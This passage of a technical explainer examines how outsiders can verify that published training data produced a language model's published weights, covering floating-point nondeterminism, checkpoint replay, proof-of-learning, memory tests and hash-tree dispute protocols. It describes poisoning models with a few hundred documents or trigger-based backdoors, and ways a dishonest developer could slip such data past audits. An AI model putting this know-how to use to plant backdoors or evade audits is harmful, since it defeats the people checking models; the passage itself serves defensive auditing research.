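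This approach fails if the harmful documents don't mention the subject. For example, a filter that removes documents about construction would miss a list of numbers written by a model that favors the firm.

Removing data may also work better for facts than for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with studies that had filtered toxic text out of pretraining, and found that those models were not consistently harder to misuse. They speculate that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't need such knowledge and can emerge without the documents that display it. If they are right, removing data should work well on a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger phrase, because the model cannot learn the phrase from anywhere else. But a general bias in favor of large firms could come from millions of ordinary news articles,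 and no filter would cleanly remove it.

### Judging an audit by the retrained model

Retraining also shows whether an audit of the data helped. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this on image classifiers, not language models. Their attacker could change labels but not images. Changing 1,500 of 50,000 labels made the classifier identify 99.7% of truck photos as deer when a faint wave pattern covered them.

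Dey and Islam ran several audits for suspicious labels. For each audit, they deleted the images it flagged, trained a new classifier on the rest and measured how often the wave pattern still worked. Their best audit uses a separate network that never saw the labels, and compares its representation of each photo with its average representation of each class. With trucks, deleting 2,981 images cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. In a version of the attack that made the classifier label dogs as cats, deleting 2,728 images cut it from 94.7% to 24.3%.

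They also trained classifiers on correct labels to see how a clean model would behave. Those classifiers still labeled 6.1% of the dogs with the wave pattern as cats, because dogs and cats look alike. An auditor who expected a clean model to make no such errors would have wrongly concluded that some of the attack remained.

A good detection score did not guarantee a safe model. On the dog photos, a standard method called Confident Learning ranked the bad labels slightly better than Dey and Islam's audit (an AUC of 0.959 against 0.951). But when both methods deleted the same number of images, the attack still worked 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after Dey and Islam's audit. The two results can differ because AUC measures the whole ranking, while only the images near the top get deleted.

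A language-model auditor should be cautious about these figures. Dey and Islam knew the trigger, so they could measure the attack directly. On ordinary photos, the poisoned truck classifier was only about three points less accurate than a clean one, and that gap came from changing 3% of the labels, a far larger share than 250 documents in a web corpus. They used one small dataset, on which a training run takes about an hour, so they could judge every audit by retraining, and they did so three times in their main comparisons. They also point out that retraining alone requires a full run and doesn't identify the bad examples.

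### Repeating part of a run

Checkpoints let an auditor repeat a stretch of training instead of all of it. Biderman and colleagues published 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and the rest from every thousandth step. They also published a script that reproduces the contents of each batch.

Suppose the model shows no preference for the construction firm at step 90,000 and a clear one at step 91,000. The auditor can load the earlier checkpoint, repeat those 1,000 steps (0.7% of the run) on the published batches, and see whether the preference appears. If it doesn't, even after several tries, something other than the published batches probably went into those steps.

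The documents that cause a behavior may come earlier in training than the behavior itself, though. Biderman and colleagues found that in Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion weights, how well the model handled a term was linked to how often the term appeared in the training text only after about 65,000 steps. A model can therefore be trained on the relevant documents long before they visibly affect its answers. In that case, an auditor who repeats only the stretch of training where the behavior appears would reproduce the behavior and might wrongly blame the documents in that stretch.

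A partial repeat also inherits whatever is already in the starting checkpoint. If someone planted the preference at step 20,000, a repeat that starts at step 130,000 will have it too, and the two models will match. The auditor cannot count on later training to remove the effects of early material. Biderman and colleagues found that the passages their largest model could recite word for word came about equally from all parts of the run.

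Retraining from scratch and stopping early avoids inheriting anything planted in a checkpoint, but leaves the end of the run untested. A partial run is also a poor guide to the finished model. Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict a model's final performance from statistics on its weights during training, and needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps for a reliable prediction.

A developer could exploit the short stretches by spreading 250 unpublished poisoned documents evenly over a Pythia run, so that each stretch between regular checkpoints contained fewer than two on average. An auditor who repeated a stretch without those documents would get a model that behaves almost exactly like the next published checkpoint, and could repeat all 143 stretches without detecting the poisoning. Leaving out the documents would change the weights slightly, but the auditor could recognize that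 change only if repeating training on the same data always produced identical weights.

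## Why does the same recipe give different weights?

If an auditor repeats 1,000 steps of an honest training run from the published checkpoint and on the published batches, the resulting weights will usually differ from the developer's. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence that the developer left something out. Most of the differences start with rounding. Machines round the same calculation differently, so the update U in s_t = U(s_{t−1}, b_t) depends on the machine as well as on the code and settings. Engineers have a fix for each cause, but the fixes slow training and are hard to maintain over a long run on a large cluster.

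### Deterministic and bitwise reproducible

A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, and a bitwise reproducible one gives exactly the same bits even on different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a training run can repeat exactly on one model of GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI training) and still give a different result from an identical run on another model. The "deterministic mode" in most training software provides only determinism.

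Documents use "reproducible" and "deterministic" differently. AMD's guide to training on its chips, *Determinism and reproducibility*, calls a run "reproducible" if its seeds are fixed and its setup is unchanged. AMD's stricter mode also avoids calculations that vary from run to run, but it generally still needs the same number of GPUs, division of work and library versions. An outside auditor rarely has the developer's machines, so a promise of determinism may not help them much.

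### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Every addition rounds, so the grouping of a sum can change its result. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The computer cannot store 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 exactly in binary, so it stores 0.1 and 0.2 as slightly too large and 0.3 as slightly too small. In the first line, 0.1 + 0.2 falls exactly halfway between two numbers the computer can store and rounds up to 0.30000000000000004. Adding 0.3 produces another exact halfway case, which also rounds up. In the second line, the errors in 0.2 and 0.3 cancel, so their sum is exactly 0.5, and adding 0.1 gives the storable number closest to 0.6. The two answers differ only in the last bit, by about 10⁻¹⁶.

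Training software uses shorter numbers, so it rounds much more coarsely. With three significant digits, (1230 + 4) + 4 gives 1230, because 1234 rounds back to 1230 both times, but 1230 + (4 + 4) gives 1240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from Thinking Machines, reports that adding four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different results, although the exact total is zero.

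### Chips add in different orders

A language model spends most of its computing time on matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a long sum of products. An ordinary processor may add the products one after another. A GPU splits the sum into many parts, computes them in parallel and then combines the partial sums.

The chip fixes part of that order. Cankaya (2026) explains in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that, for 16-bit inputs, each hardware unit in NVIDIA's A100 adds eight products to a running total at once, and one instruction chains two of these units. Programmers can decide how to combine instructions but cannot change the order inside one, and other GPU generations have different arrangements. The rest of the order depends on software. cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication, picks a routine based on the matrices'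 shapes, and a new version may pick a different one.

The remedy is to make every machine do the arithmetic in the same order. Donaghy and colleagues did this in RepOps, the library they wrote to train Open-1B. RepOps gives the same bits on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs, but it is slower because chips can't use the order that is fastest for them. For running finished models, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes ReproFuse, in which the order depends only on the size of the problem. In the paper's tests, the matrix multiplication layers gave identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. An earlier method, LayerCast, calculates in 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which reduces the differences but does not remove them.

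According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the order of addition is the main source of numerical differences, which affect training as well as use. Fixing the order is therefore the most important remedy, but the smaller causes matter too, because a single different bit makes a bitwise comparison fail.

### Different instructions for the same formula

Models constantly calculate a × b + c. Some hardware instructions round the product and then the sum, while a fused multiply-add rounds only once, at the end. With three digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0088 with one rounding but 0.01 with two, because 5.6088 becomes 5.61 before the subtraction. Compilers, which translate a program into machine instructions, automatically determine when to fuse the two operations, and the result varies with the hardware. RepOps never fuses them on any machine.

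Chips also differ in how they handle extremely small numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, values below about 10⁻³⁸ need a special format that is less precise and slow to calculate with. Apple's GPUs replace these values with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default. Donaghy and colleagues could not make Apple's chips keep the small values, so RepOps sets them to zero on every chip. They match the least capable machine throughout RepOps.

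Functions such as exponentials and square roots cause a similar problem. NVIDIA's GPUs have special circuits that approximate them, and Cankaya found that the results differ from correctly rounded ones by up to two units in the last place. Programmers can avoid these approximations at some loss of speed. Cankaya notes that DeepSeek's tools use strict rounding by default and fast approximations only when a programmer asks for them.

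### Random numbers and data order

Two machines given the same seed can produce different random numbers, because each platform has its own generator. Even on one NVIDIA GPU, the numbers can depend on how the software divides the work among parallel lanes. Donaghy and colleagues use a generator that calculates the random number at position i directly from the seed and i, so the result doesn't depend on the number of lanes or the chip.

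Data order is a bigger problem, because two runs with different batches are not doing the same calculation even before rounding. Ordinary data-loading software often forms different batches when the number of GPUs changes. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues put the training text into one fixed sequence of windows, W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, each 4,097 tokens long. If there are R GPUs, numbered from 0, GPU r gets window W_m whenever

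m mod R = r

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Suppose a training step uses W₀ to W₇. With four GPUs, GPU 1 gets W₁ and W₅. With two GPUs, it gets W₁, W₃, W₅ and W₇. In both cases the step covers the same eight windows.

Small oversights can make a training run unreproducible. The shuffling of each data source depends partly on a number calculated from the source's name. Python's built-in function for calculating this number gives a different result each time the program starts, so Donaghy and colleagues used a standard function that always gives the same result.

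### Adding gradients across machines

In a cluster, each GPU calculates a gradient on its own share of the batch, and the cluster adds the gradients before changing the weights. Communication software can pass partial sums around a ring of GPUs or combine them in a tree, which adds the same numbers in a different order. It may choose between these methods based on the network.

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The training error drifted on one type of machine but not on another, and engineers spent three days finding the reason by hand. The communication software had built a different tree on each type, and there was no mistake in the model, the data or the settings.

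For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues wrote communication code that adds gradients in a fixed order. The GPUs inside a machine add their gradients in numerical order. The machines then combine their totals in fixed pairs, so four machines always calculate (M₁ + M₂) + (M₃ + M₄). A single machine can therefore imitate the cluster by doing the same additions one at a time.

### How a last-bit difference grows

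A difference in the last bit would hardly matter if it stayed that small, but training can amplify it. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the weights w by

w_t = w_{t−1} − η ∇L(w_{t−1})

where ∇L is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose that a second run has slightly different weights, w + δ. Its gradient then differs by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the same table of gradient changes that influence functions need. After one step, the gap between the runs is

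δ_t ≈ δ_{t−1} − ηH δ_{t−1}

In a direction where the loss has curvature h, each training step with learning rate η multiplies the gap between two runs' weights by 1 − ηh. The gap shrinks if the loss curves gently upward and grows if it curves downward, where h is negative.

For example, if ηh is −0.01, the gap grows by 1% per step. A 32-bit rounding error of about 6 parts in 100 million would then become as large as the weight itself after about 1,700 steps. The first OLMo trained for roughly 590,000 steps. This only illustrates how quickly small gaps can grow, because real training uses a more complicated update, the curvature keeps changing, and each step adds new rounding errors.

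*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports experiments on image classifiers that changed only the last bit of one weight before training. After one pass through the data, the accuracy of the changed and unchanged models already differed by 0.18 percentage points. By the end of training, one-bit changes produced about as much variation between runs as the usual sources of randomness.

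A small difference between two models has more time to grow when training is longer. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes a test in which researchers multiplied a single weight by 1.001. After a short training run, the changed and unchanged models still agreed much more than models with different seeds. After 128 passes through the data, they disagreed on 5.14% of cases, compared with 5.19% for models with different seeds.

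The timing of a disturbance also matters. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that tiny disturbances reliably make runs diverge during an early "chaotic" phase, and that this effect fades quickly as training continues. An auditor who repeats a stretch near the end of a run can therefore expect weights closer to the original than one who starts from scratch, though still not bit-for-bit identical.

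*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured this directly by training language models with about 1 billion weights several times with the same seed, code, settings and starting weights. Two runs used the same machine, and a third used another machine with the same model of GPU. The runs first differed at step 1, when only the weights in the normalization parts of the last layers were still equal. The researchers take this as a sign that the difference enters when the model first calculates its predictions (the forward pass) and the gradient (the backward pass).

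At the end of training, a rerun's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.110 with the original's, where 1 means two sets of weights point in the same direction and a value close to 0 means they are unrelated. Models with different seeds scored 0.0004. The rerun scored a little higher, possibly because it had the same starting weights as the original, but its final weights were almost entirely different. A rerun can therefore end up far from the published weights even if it was done honestly and the developer withheld nothing.

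### GPUs are not simply random

A GPU's thousands of cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. This can change the rounding in atomic additions, in which every core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. People often attribute these differences to this randomness, but Thinking Machines found that the calculations for running a typical language model contain no atomic additions. When they repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

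Training can also be repeatable, at least on a small scale. *A PDE-based Explanation of Extreme Numerical Sensitivities and Edge of Stability* (2022) reports three training runs of a small network with the same seeds, which had the same accuracy at all 11 points listed over 200 passes through the data.

Chat services still give different answers to the same question, even when the software always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines traced this to batch size, the number of users' requests a server handles together, which changes with demand. A different batch size changes the shape of the matrices, so the software adds numbers in a different order. The server is deterministic for a given group of requests, but a user cannot see or control how many other people are using it.

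Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

They fixed this by making the order of addition independent of batch size. For example, ordinary software may split a sum of 1,000 entries into four groups of 250 at one moment and into a different number of groups at another. Their version always uses groups of 256, plus a smaller group for any remainder. All 1,000 answers then came out identical, but matrix multiplication lost about 20% of its speed.

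An auditor who compares a released model with a retrained one should run both on the same equipment with the same batch size, because the test setup could otherwise cause some of the differences in behavior. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the accuracy of one reasoning model with 7 billion weights varied by up to 9% when researchers changed only the GPUs and the batch size.

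### Predicting a GPU's rounding in software

If rounding follows fixed rules, another machine should be able to imitate it. Cankaya, a researcher at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, demonstrated this in June 2026. His program runs on an ordinary processor and works out how a particular NVIDIA GPU would round each step of a calculation.

To build it, Cankaya had to copy the order in which each chip adds numbers, the routines cuBLAS uses for each matrix shape, and the compiler's fusing of operations. For the GPU's approximate exponential function, he recorded the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table.

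He tested the program on Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights. It predicted every bit for one of the two main parts of a layer on four GPU models (the A100, L40, L40S and H100). For the other part, the attention calculation, it matched all 71 million values he checked on a text of 4,000 tokens. The program still cannot imitate some of NVIDIA's proprietary routines, which cuBLAS occasionally uses on the H100 for short texts.

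Cankaya also ran unmodified software on GPUs and found that it always gave the same bits when the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work across GPUs and batch size were the same. This held across different physical cards of the same model. The number of other requests in the batch could change a result, but their content never did. The only true randomness he found came from atomic additions in a few routines that unpack compressed weights.

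Neither Thinking Machines' analysis nor Cankaya's emulator covers training. A training run normally has a fixed batch size, so the main cause that Thinking Machines identified mostly disappears. But training adds the backward pass and communication between GPUs, and Cankaya warns that both can introduce atomic additions. Thinking Machines notes that avoiding atomic additions in the backward pass of the attention calculation hurts performance.

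In AMD's tests on a small version of DeepSeek-V4, a recent Chinese model, two sets of fast routines made training runs differ, in both cases only in the backward pass. AMD's engineers got repeatable runs by switching off a long list of fast routines, but the resulting setup needs so much memory that it works only on short texts. They describe it as a way to check correctness, not to train models.

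### Matching training runs bit for bit

Zhou and colleagues at the University of Michigan and ByteDance have the strongest evidence that large training runs can match bit for bit. Their system, OpGuard, records a short fingerprint of the numbers that enter and leave each operation in the model, then compares two runs to find the first operation where their bits differ.

In one ByteDance training run on about a thousand GPUs, a warning appeared after more than 3,000 steps, and engineers spent five days failing to find the cause. Using OpGuard, a tool built to find bugs, they found it in about 15 minutes. A flaw in the backward pass had occasionally corrupted a few numbers on one GPU, and the damage had spread to most of the others before anyone noticed.

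Zhou and colleagues used OpGuard on 20 such failures and on jobs with up to 512 accelerators. In the 11 cases with reliable records, finding the cause by hand had taken four hours to 14 days. The engineers estimated that it took five to 30 minutes with OpGuard. The runs did not need identical software. Bits often still matched between versions of the code several changes apart, and sometimes between different training frameworks.

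This worked because the team controlled the harmless sources of variation instead of trying to make everything deterministic. The table lists what they had to hold fixed.

| What must stay fixed | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| Random seeds, shuffling settings and position in the data | The runs use different batches or random choices |
| Library versions, number formats and choice of routines | The same formula rounds differently |
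| GPU design and number of active cores | cuBLAS may add in a different order |
| Communication method and network layout | Gradients add up in a different order |
| Everything saved at a checkpoint, including the optimizer's records and counters | The resumed run starts from a different state |
| Division of each layer across GPUs | Sums inside the layer split at different points |

In one of the failures, two items in a checkpoint had the same name, so loading it reset a step counter to zero and the resumed run diverged immediately. An auditor who repeats training from a checkpoint that is missing part of the training state would see the same kind of mismatch.

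Zhou and colleagues also argue against accepting results that are merely close, because it is hard to choose a tolerance that ignores rounding without also ignoring real errors, such as a few missing rows in a gradient. When they removed their controls and accepted differences up to 0.001, OpGuard pinpointed only 7 of the 20 failures. An auditor looking for a few withheld documents has the same difficulty, because those documents would also change the gradient only slightly.

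OpGuard's fingerprints catch almost any accidental change, but a dishonest developer could get around them. Swapping two rows of a table leaves the fingerprint the same, and someone could design other changes that cancel out. A lineage check needs a state hash that nobody can get around this way.

### What remains unsolved at scale

Different hardware is the most obvious obstacle. A developer may train a model on one generation of GPU, and an auditor may have only a later one. Reproducible operators solve this if the developer used them from the start. For runs that used ordinary software, the auditor would need either the same type of GPU or an emulator that also covers training, and nobody has yet demonstrated such an emulator.

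Faulty hardware is harder to handle. Zhou and colleagues found 21 machines that had passed the manufacturers' health checks but produced wrong results during training. In another case, a fault appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not in a repeat on 512, because the repeat did not include the bad machine. If a chip makes an undetected error during an honest run, even a perfect repeat on healthy hardware will not match the original at that step.

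Library updates can change results a lot or not at all. Cankaya compared versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs, and found that a model's internal activity shifted by 1% to 5%. Between versions 12.8 and 12.9, nothing changed on the A100 GPU. A developer who wants others to repeat a run has to publish the exact versions and the step at which any of them changed, since a run of several months may well include an upgrade.

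The layout of the cluster matters most for the largest models, because developers have to split the calculation for a single layer across several GPUs. Zhou and colleagues can compare runs with different splits, but only in a mode where every GPU does the whole calculation. This mode loses the benefit of splitting and cannot reproduce, bit for bit, a finished run that split its layers.

Several groups have solved parts of this problem. Google trained its PaLM model so that restarting from any checkpoint gave identical results, but Zhou and colleagues note that this required tight control over all the hardware and software, and that one library upgrade could break such a system. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that DeepSeek made the training software for DeepSeek-V4 deterministic from start to finish. Outsiders cannot use this to check the model because DeepSeek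 does not publish its training data. Open-1B comes with both its training data and bitwise reproducible training, but it has only 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 48 GPUs.

A developer also has to plan for reproducibility before training starts. If a finished run used atomic additions, the result depended on the order in which the cores finished, and the developer almost certainly has no record of that order. Publishing the data, the code and every checkpoint afterward would not let anyone reproduce the weights bit for bit.

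## Can outsiders prove that the published data produced the published weights?

Because of rounding, an auditor who correctly repeats a stretch of training will usually get slightly different weights from the developer's. The auditor can accept any result that is close enough, or the developer can arrange the arithmetic so that the weights match to the last bit. Researchers tried the first approach first because it works with ordinary training software. It can expose a developer who invents a training run or hides a lot of data, but 250 poisoned documents are probably too few to detect this way. An exact check can reveal a single undisclosed document, but only if the developer prepared for such a check before training started.

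### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted developers to be able to show that they had done the work of training a model. One of their examples is a dispute over a stolen model, in which the owner and the thief both claim to have trained it. The owner can settle the dispute by producing a log of the training run.

The log contains the weights at regular intervals, the settings, a list of the examples used in each step, and hashes of those examples. The verifier first checks that the starting weights look like fresh random numbers. If training began from an existing model, the developer has to supply a log for that model too. The verifier then repeats some of the intervals. Starting from the logged weights W_t, the verifier trains for k steps on the listed examples, arrives at W′_{t+k}, and accepts the interval if

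d(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. To save computing time, the verifier repeats only the few intervals in each pass through the data where the weights moved furthest. Honest training moves the weights a little at a time, so a forger who made up most of the log would probably have a large jump somewhere.

The tolerance has to be larger than the differences between honest repeats but smaller than the distance between two separately trained models. Jia and colleagues measured both for a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps. Repeating one step gave an error of about 0.1% of the distance between separately trained models, while repeating the whole run gave an error of about 96% of that distance. The software's deterministic mode cut the whole-run error to 57%, but it didn't help with a larger classifier. The verifier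 therefore has to repeat short intervals of training.

This works reasonably well for deciding who trained a model. An auditor has the harder task of finding out whether a developer who did all the work left something off the list of examples. Jia and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance, δ, to about the average size of a few training updates. In Souly and colleagues' attack on their largest model, the 250 poisoned documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, or 1,700 each. One such document would make up about one token in 2,400 of a 4-million-token batch from the first OLMo. Its effect on a single update would normally be far smaller than a tolerance of several updates. The verifier might not even repeat that interval, because the weights would not have moved unusually far.

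A successful check doesn't even show that the developer trained on the listed examples. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) concludes that the check shows only that the next checkpoint is plausible, because many different checkpoints can lie within the tolerance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how to replace the listed examples with others that produce almost the same update, which could let a developer train on one document and list another. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), researchers have also found ways to produce false logs with little compute, so the method is unreliable even for ownership disputes.

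### Testing what the model remembers

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took up the auditor's question directly. Their developer hands over a transcript of the run, with the data in order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The auditor can repeat a suspicious stretch, as in proof-of-learning, and calculate

error = ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / ½(‖Ŵ_i − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖)

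Here W_{i−1} and W_i are the published checkpoints at the start and end of the stretch, Ŵ_i is the auditor's own result, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary distance. Dividing by how far the weights moved makes errors comparable across short and long stretches. The auditor reports a mismatch if the error exceeds a chosen threshold.

Repeating every stretch would cost as much as the original training, so Choi and colleagues also developed a test that requires no training. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

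memory(d, W) = average loss on texts held out of training − loss on d

In GPT-2 and Pythia models, this number jumped just after the model trained on a document and then slowly fell. An auditor can take 1% of the documents from each stretch of training and check whether the jump comes at the right checkpoint. If a developer made up the checkpoints, the jump won't be there. The researchers could try this on Pythia because its makers had published the exact data order.

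The protocol is also meant to stop a developer from inventing data afterward to fit existing weights. The developer must calculate the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset and a number the developer chooses, then use that seed to set the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the data order. A developer who swaps documents after training would have to explain why the checkpoints show signs of a different order. The memory test and this seed check together take about 1.3% as much computation as the training run.

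Choi and colleagues tried to fool these checks with a GPT-2 model of 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. They joined parts of two runs, made up checkpoints by averaging real ones, and left out data they claimed to have used. The memory test exposed all three, even when they left out only 5% of a stretch.

Undisclosed additions to the training data are the main concern for planted behavior, and the memory test cannot find them because the auditor has no copy of the extra documents. Choi and colleagues instead looked for stretches of training where the weights had moved unusually far, and repeated those stretches. This revealed an extra 5% of programming code in a single stretch, or about 25 million tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents total about one-sixtieth as many tokens, and a developer could scatter them over the whole run. Choi and colleagues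 acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect backdoors inserted with small additions of data or small direct edits to the weights. A developer could also leave out some listed data to offset the additions, so that the weights move by a normal amount.

### Checking each step as it happens

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes Proof-of-Training-Steps, which checks individual updates during training. The trainer gives the auditor the weights before and after a step, along with the batch and the settings. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last few layers, and reports a mismatch if those layers differ from the trainer's by more than a threshold. The auditor sets the threshold from the spread among honest repeats.

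Leaving out the earlier layers makes the check up to three times faster than the training step. The result for the last layers stays the same because a single step calculates every gradient from the same starting weights. When the auditor checks several steps at once, the frozen early layers no longer match the trainer's updated ones, and Seddik and colleagues found that detection got worse.

They tested the method by fine-tuning four chat models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. They secretly poisoned part of a batch so that a trigger made the model refuse ordinary requests or comply with harmful ones. With 10% of the batch poisoned, checking only the last layer exposed the poisoning in three of the four models. For the fourth, the auditor had to check a few more layers unless at least 50% of the batch was poisoned.

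The smallest poisoned share tested was 10%, so the results don't show that the method would catch a smaller one. A single poisoned document in a batch of 4 million tokens would be about 0.04% of the batch, some 240 times smaller. The check also needs the weights before and after every step, which a supervisor inside a company could get more easily than an outsider.

The auditor must also have the same hardware as the trainer. A tolerance may then be unnecessary, since Zhou and colleagues got large training runs to match bit for bit once they controlled the hardware and software. Outsiders usually have different machines, so they need a method that gives exact matches across different chips.

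### Recording how the trainer rounded

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a client who pays a company to train a model, later suspects foul play, and asks an auditor to repeat the training from the same recipe and compare the results. The company keeps a log of its rounding decisions so that the auditor can get an exact match.

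The trainer and the auditor both calculate in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. Different GPUs disagree only in the last digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding usually removes the difference. Rounding fails when the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If both sides rounded to whole numbers, for example, 2.3001 and 2.3002 would both become 2. But if the trainer got 2.4999 and the auditor got 2.5001, one would round to 2 and the other to 3, and the two runs would soon drift apart. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way, so 2.5001 becomes 2.

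Copying every rounding direction would cause new errors. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, an auditor who gets 1.9999 and copies that direction will end up with 1. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for results close to the halfway point, and the auditor rounds all other results as usual.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2 on a small collection of Shakespeare. They tested every pairing of trainer and auditor across three NVIDIA GPU models, and the two runs produced identical final weights each time. Without the log, the runs diverged even with the extra rounding.

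The size of the log is the method's biggest weakness. For GPT-2, it took up about 20 megabytes per 512-token step after compression, although the auditor needed only about 21 of its 92 million entries. At the same rate per token, a log for the first OLMo's 2.46 trillion tokens would take up about 96 million gigabytes, without accounting for OLMo being a much larger model. The researchers also leave training on many GPUs at once to future work.

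A dishonest trainer could also falsify the log. The auditor follows it only in the few cases near a halfway point, so falsifying it would just let the trainer choose among many slightly different models, all trained on the right data. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives the trainer too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, but say the question needs more study.

### Finding the first step that differs

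Srivastava and colleagues use a hash tree to compare two long runs without sending every checkpoint back and forth. The trainer hashes the weights at each checkpoint with SHA-256, a standard function. Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 output, a protection that OpGuard's fingerprints lacked. The trainer then hashes neighboring pairs of hashes together and repeats this with the results until one hash remains, called the root. The root is 32 bytes long, and changing any checkpoint changes it.

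The auditor repeats the training and builds a tree in the same way. If the two roots are equal, the runs matched at every checkpoint. If not, the auditor compares the hashes for the first half of the run. If those differ, the first disagreement lies in that half; otherwise it lies in the second. Each comparison halves the part left to search, so 20 rounds would be enough for the first OLMo's roughly 590,000 steps. The search ends at two neighboring checkpoints, where the parties agree on the earlier one and disagree on the later one. A judge then has to repeat only the training between them.

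*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the judge's work further. Most of the team came from Gensyn, the company that later released Open-1B. A client gives the same training job to two or more companies, and a referee with little computing power steps in if the results differ. For a fully open model, one party would be the developer and the other an auditor who had retrained it.

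In the first phase, the parties look for the step where they first disagree. Suppose a run has 80,000 steps and each party saved 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. Comparing the hashes of these checkpoints narrows the disagreement to 4,000 steps. Both parties repeat those steps and save 20 more checkpoints, which narrows it to 200 steps. Two more rounds narrow it to 10 steps and then to one. Each party repeats 4,210 steps in all, about 5% of the run.

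In the second phase, the parties look within that step for the first operation, such as a matrix multiplication, where their inputs match but their results differ. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Arun and colleagues make each checkpoint's hash the root of a tree over the records of all the operations in the step that produced it, to keep a party from changing its account of the step between phases.

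The referee will accept the right result if at least one party is honest. If every party cheats in the same way, there is no disagreement to investigate and the wrong result stands. The procedure also assumes that honest parties always get identical bits, and Arun and colleagues wrote the first version of the RepOps library to make this possible.

The main benefit of this procedure for an auditor is that other people can check an accusation. An outsider who spent a large sum on retraining and found a mismatch would otherwise have only their word against the developer's. If both parties cooperate, anyone with an ordinary computer could settle the dispute. Srivastava and colleagues propose that a trainer who refuses to reveal part of its hash tree within a set time should fail the audit.

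### Proofs that don't require repeating the work

A cryptographic proof would let an auditor verify the training without repeating any of it. Along with the weights, the developer would produce a short mathematical certificate that the computation had followed the training procedure, and anyone could check the certificate quickly. In some versions, the certificate reveals nothing about the training data.

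Producing the certificate takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself, according to Arun and colleagues. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million weights. Their own method took six seconds for the same kind of task. At 22 minutes per step, proving a run with as many steps as Open-1B's would take more than three years, even for this network, which is 160 times smaller than Open-1B. Newer systems may well be faster, but proving the pretraining of a large model would require a speedup of several thousand times.

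### Open-1B, a model built for replay

Donaghy and colleagues designed Open-1B so that outsiders could check it exactly. The model has 1.61 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens over 80,957 steps on 48 GPUs. Gensyn published the pretraining data, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps, a state hash for every step, and software that can replay any part of the run on any chip that RepOps supports.

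A single seed, 42, fixes every random choice. One random number generator uses it to choose which source, such as web pages or code, supplies the next document. Two others set the order of the files within each source and of the documents within each file. Each checkpoint records how far the run had gotten in each source and any text left over from the last document. An auditor can therefore start reading the data from a checkpoint and get the same batches as the original run.

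The hash for each step covers the batch, the gradients, the weights and the optimizer state. Including the optimizer state is useful because Open-1B stores its weights in a 16-bit format, so a tiny change in the gradient, such as one extra document might cause, could be lost to rounding and leave many weights unchanged. The optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients in 32 bits, where the change is much more likely to show up, and one changed bit is enough to change the hash.

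To replay a step, one machine does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn:

1. It loads the state from before the step and rebuilds the batch.
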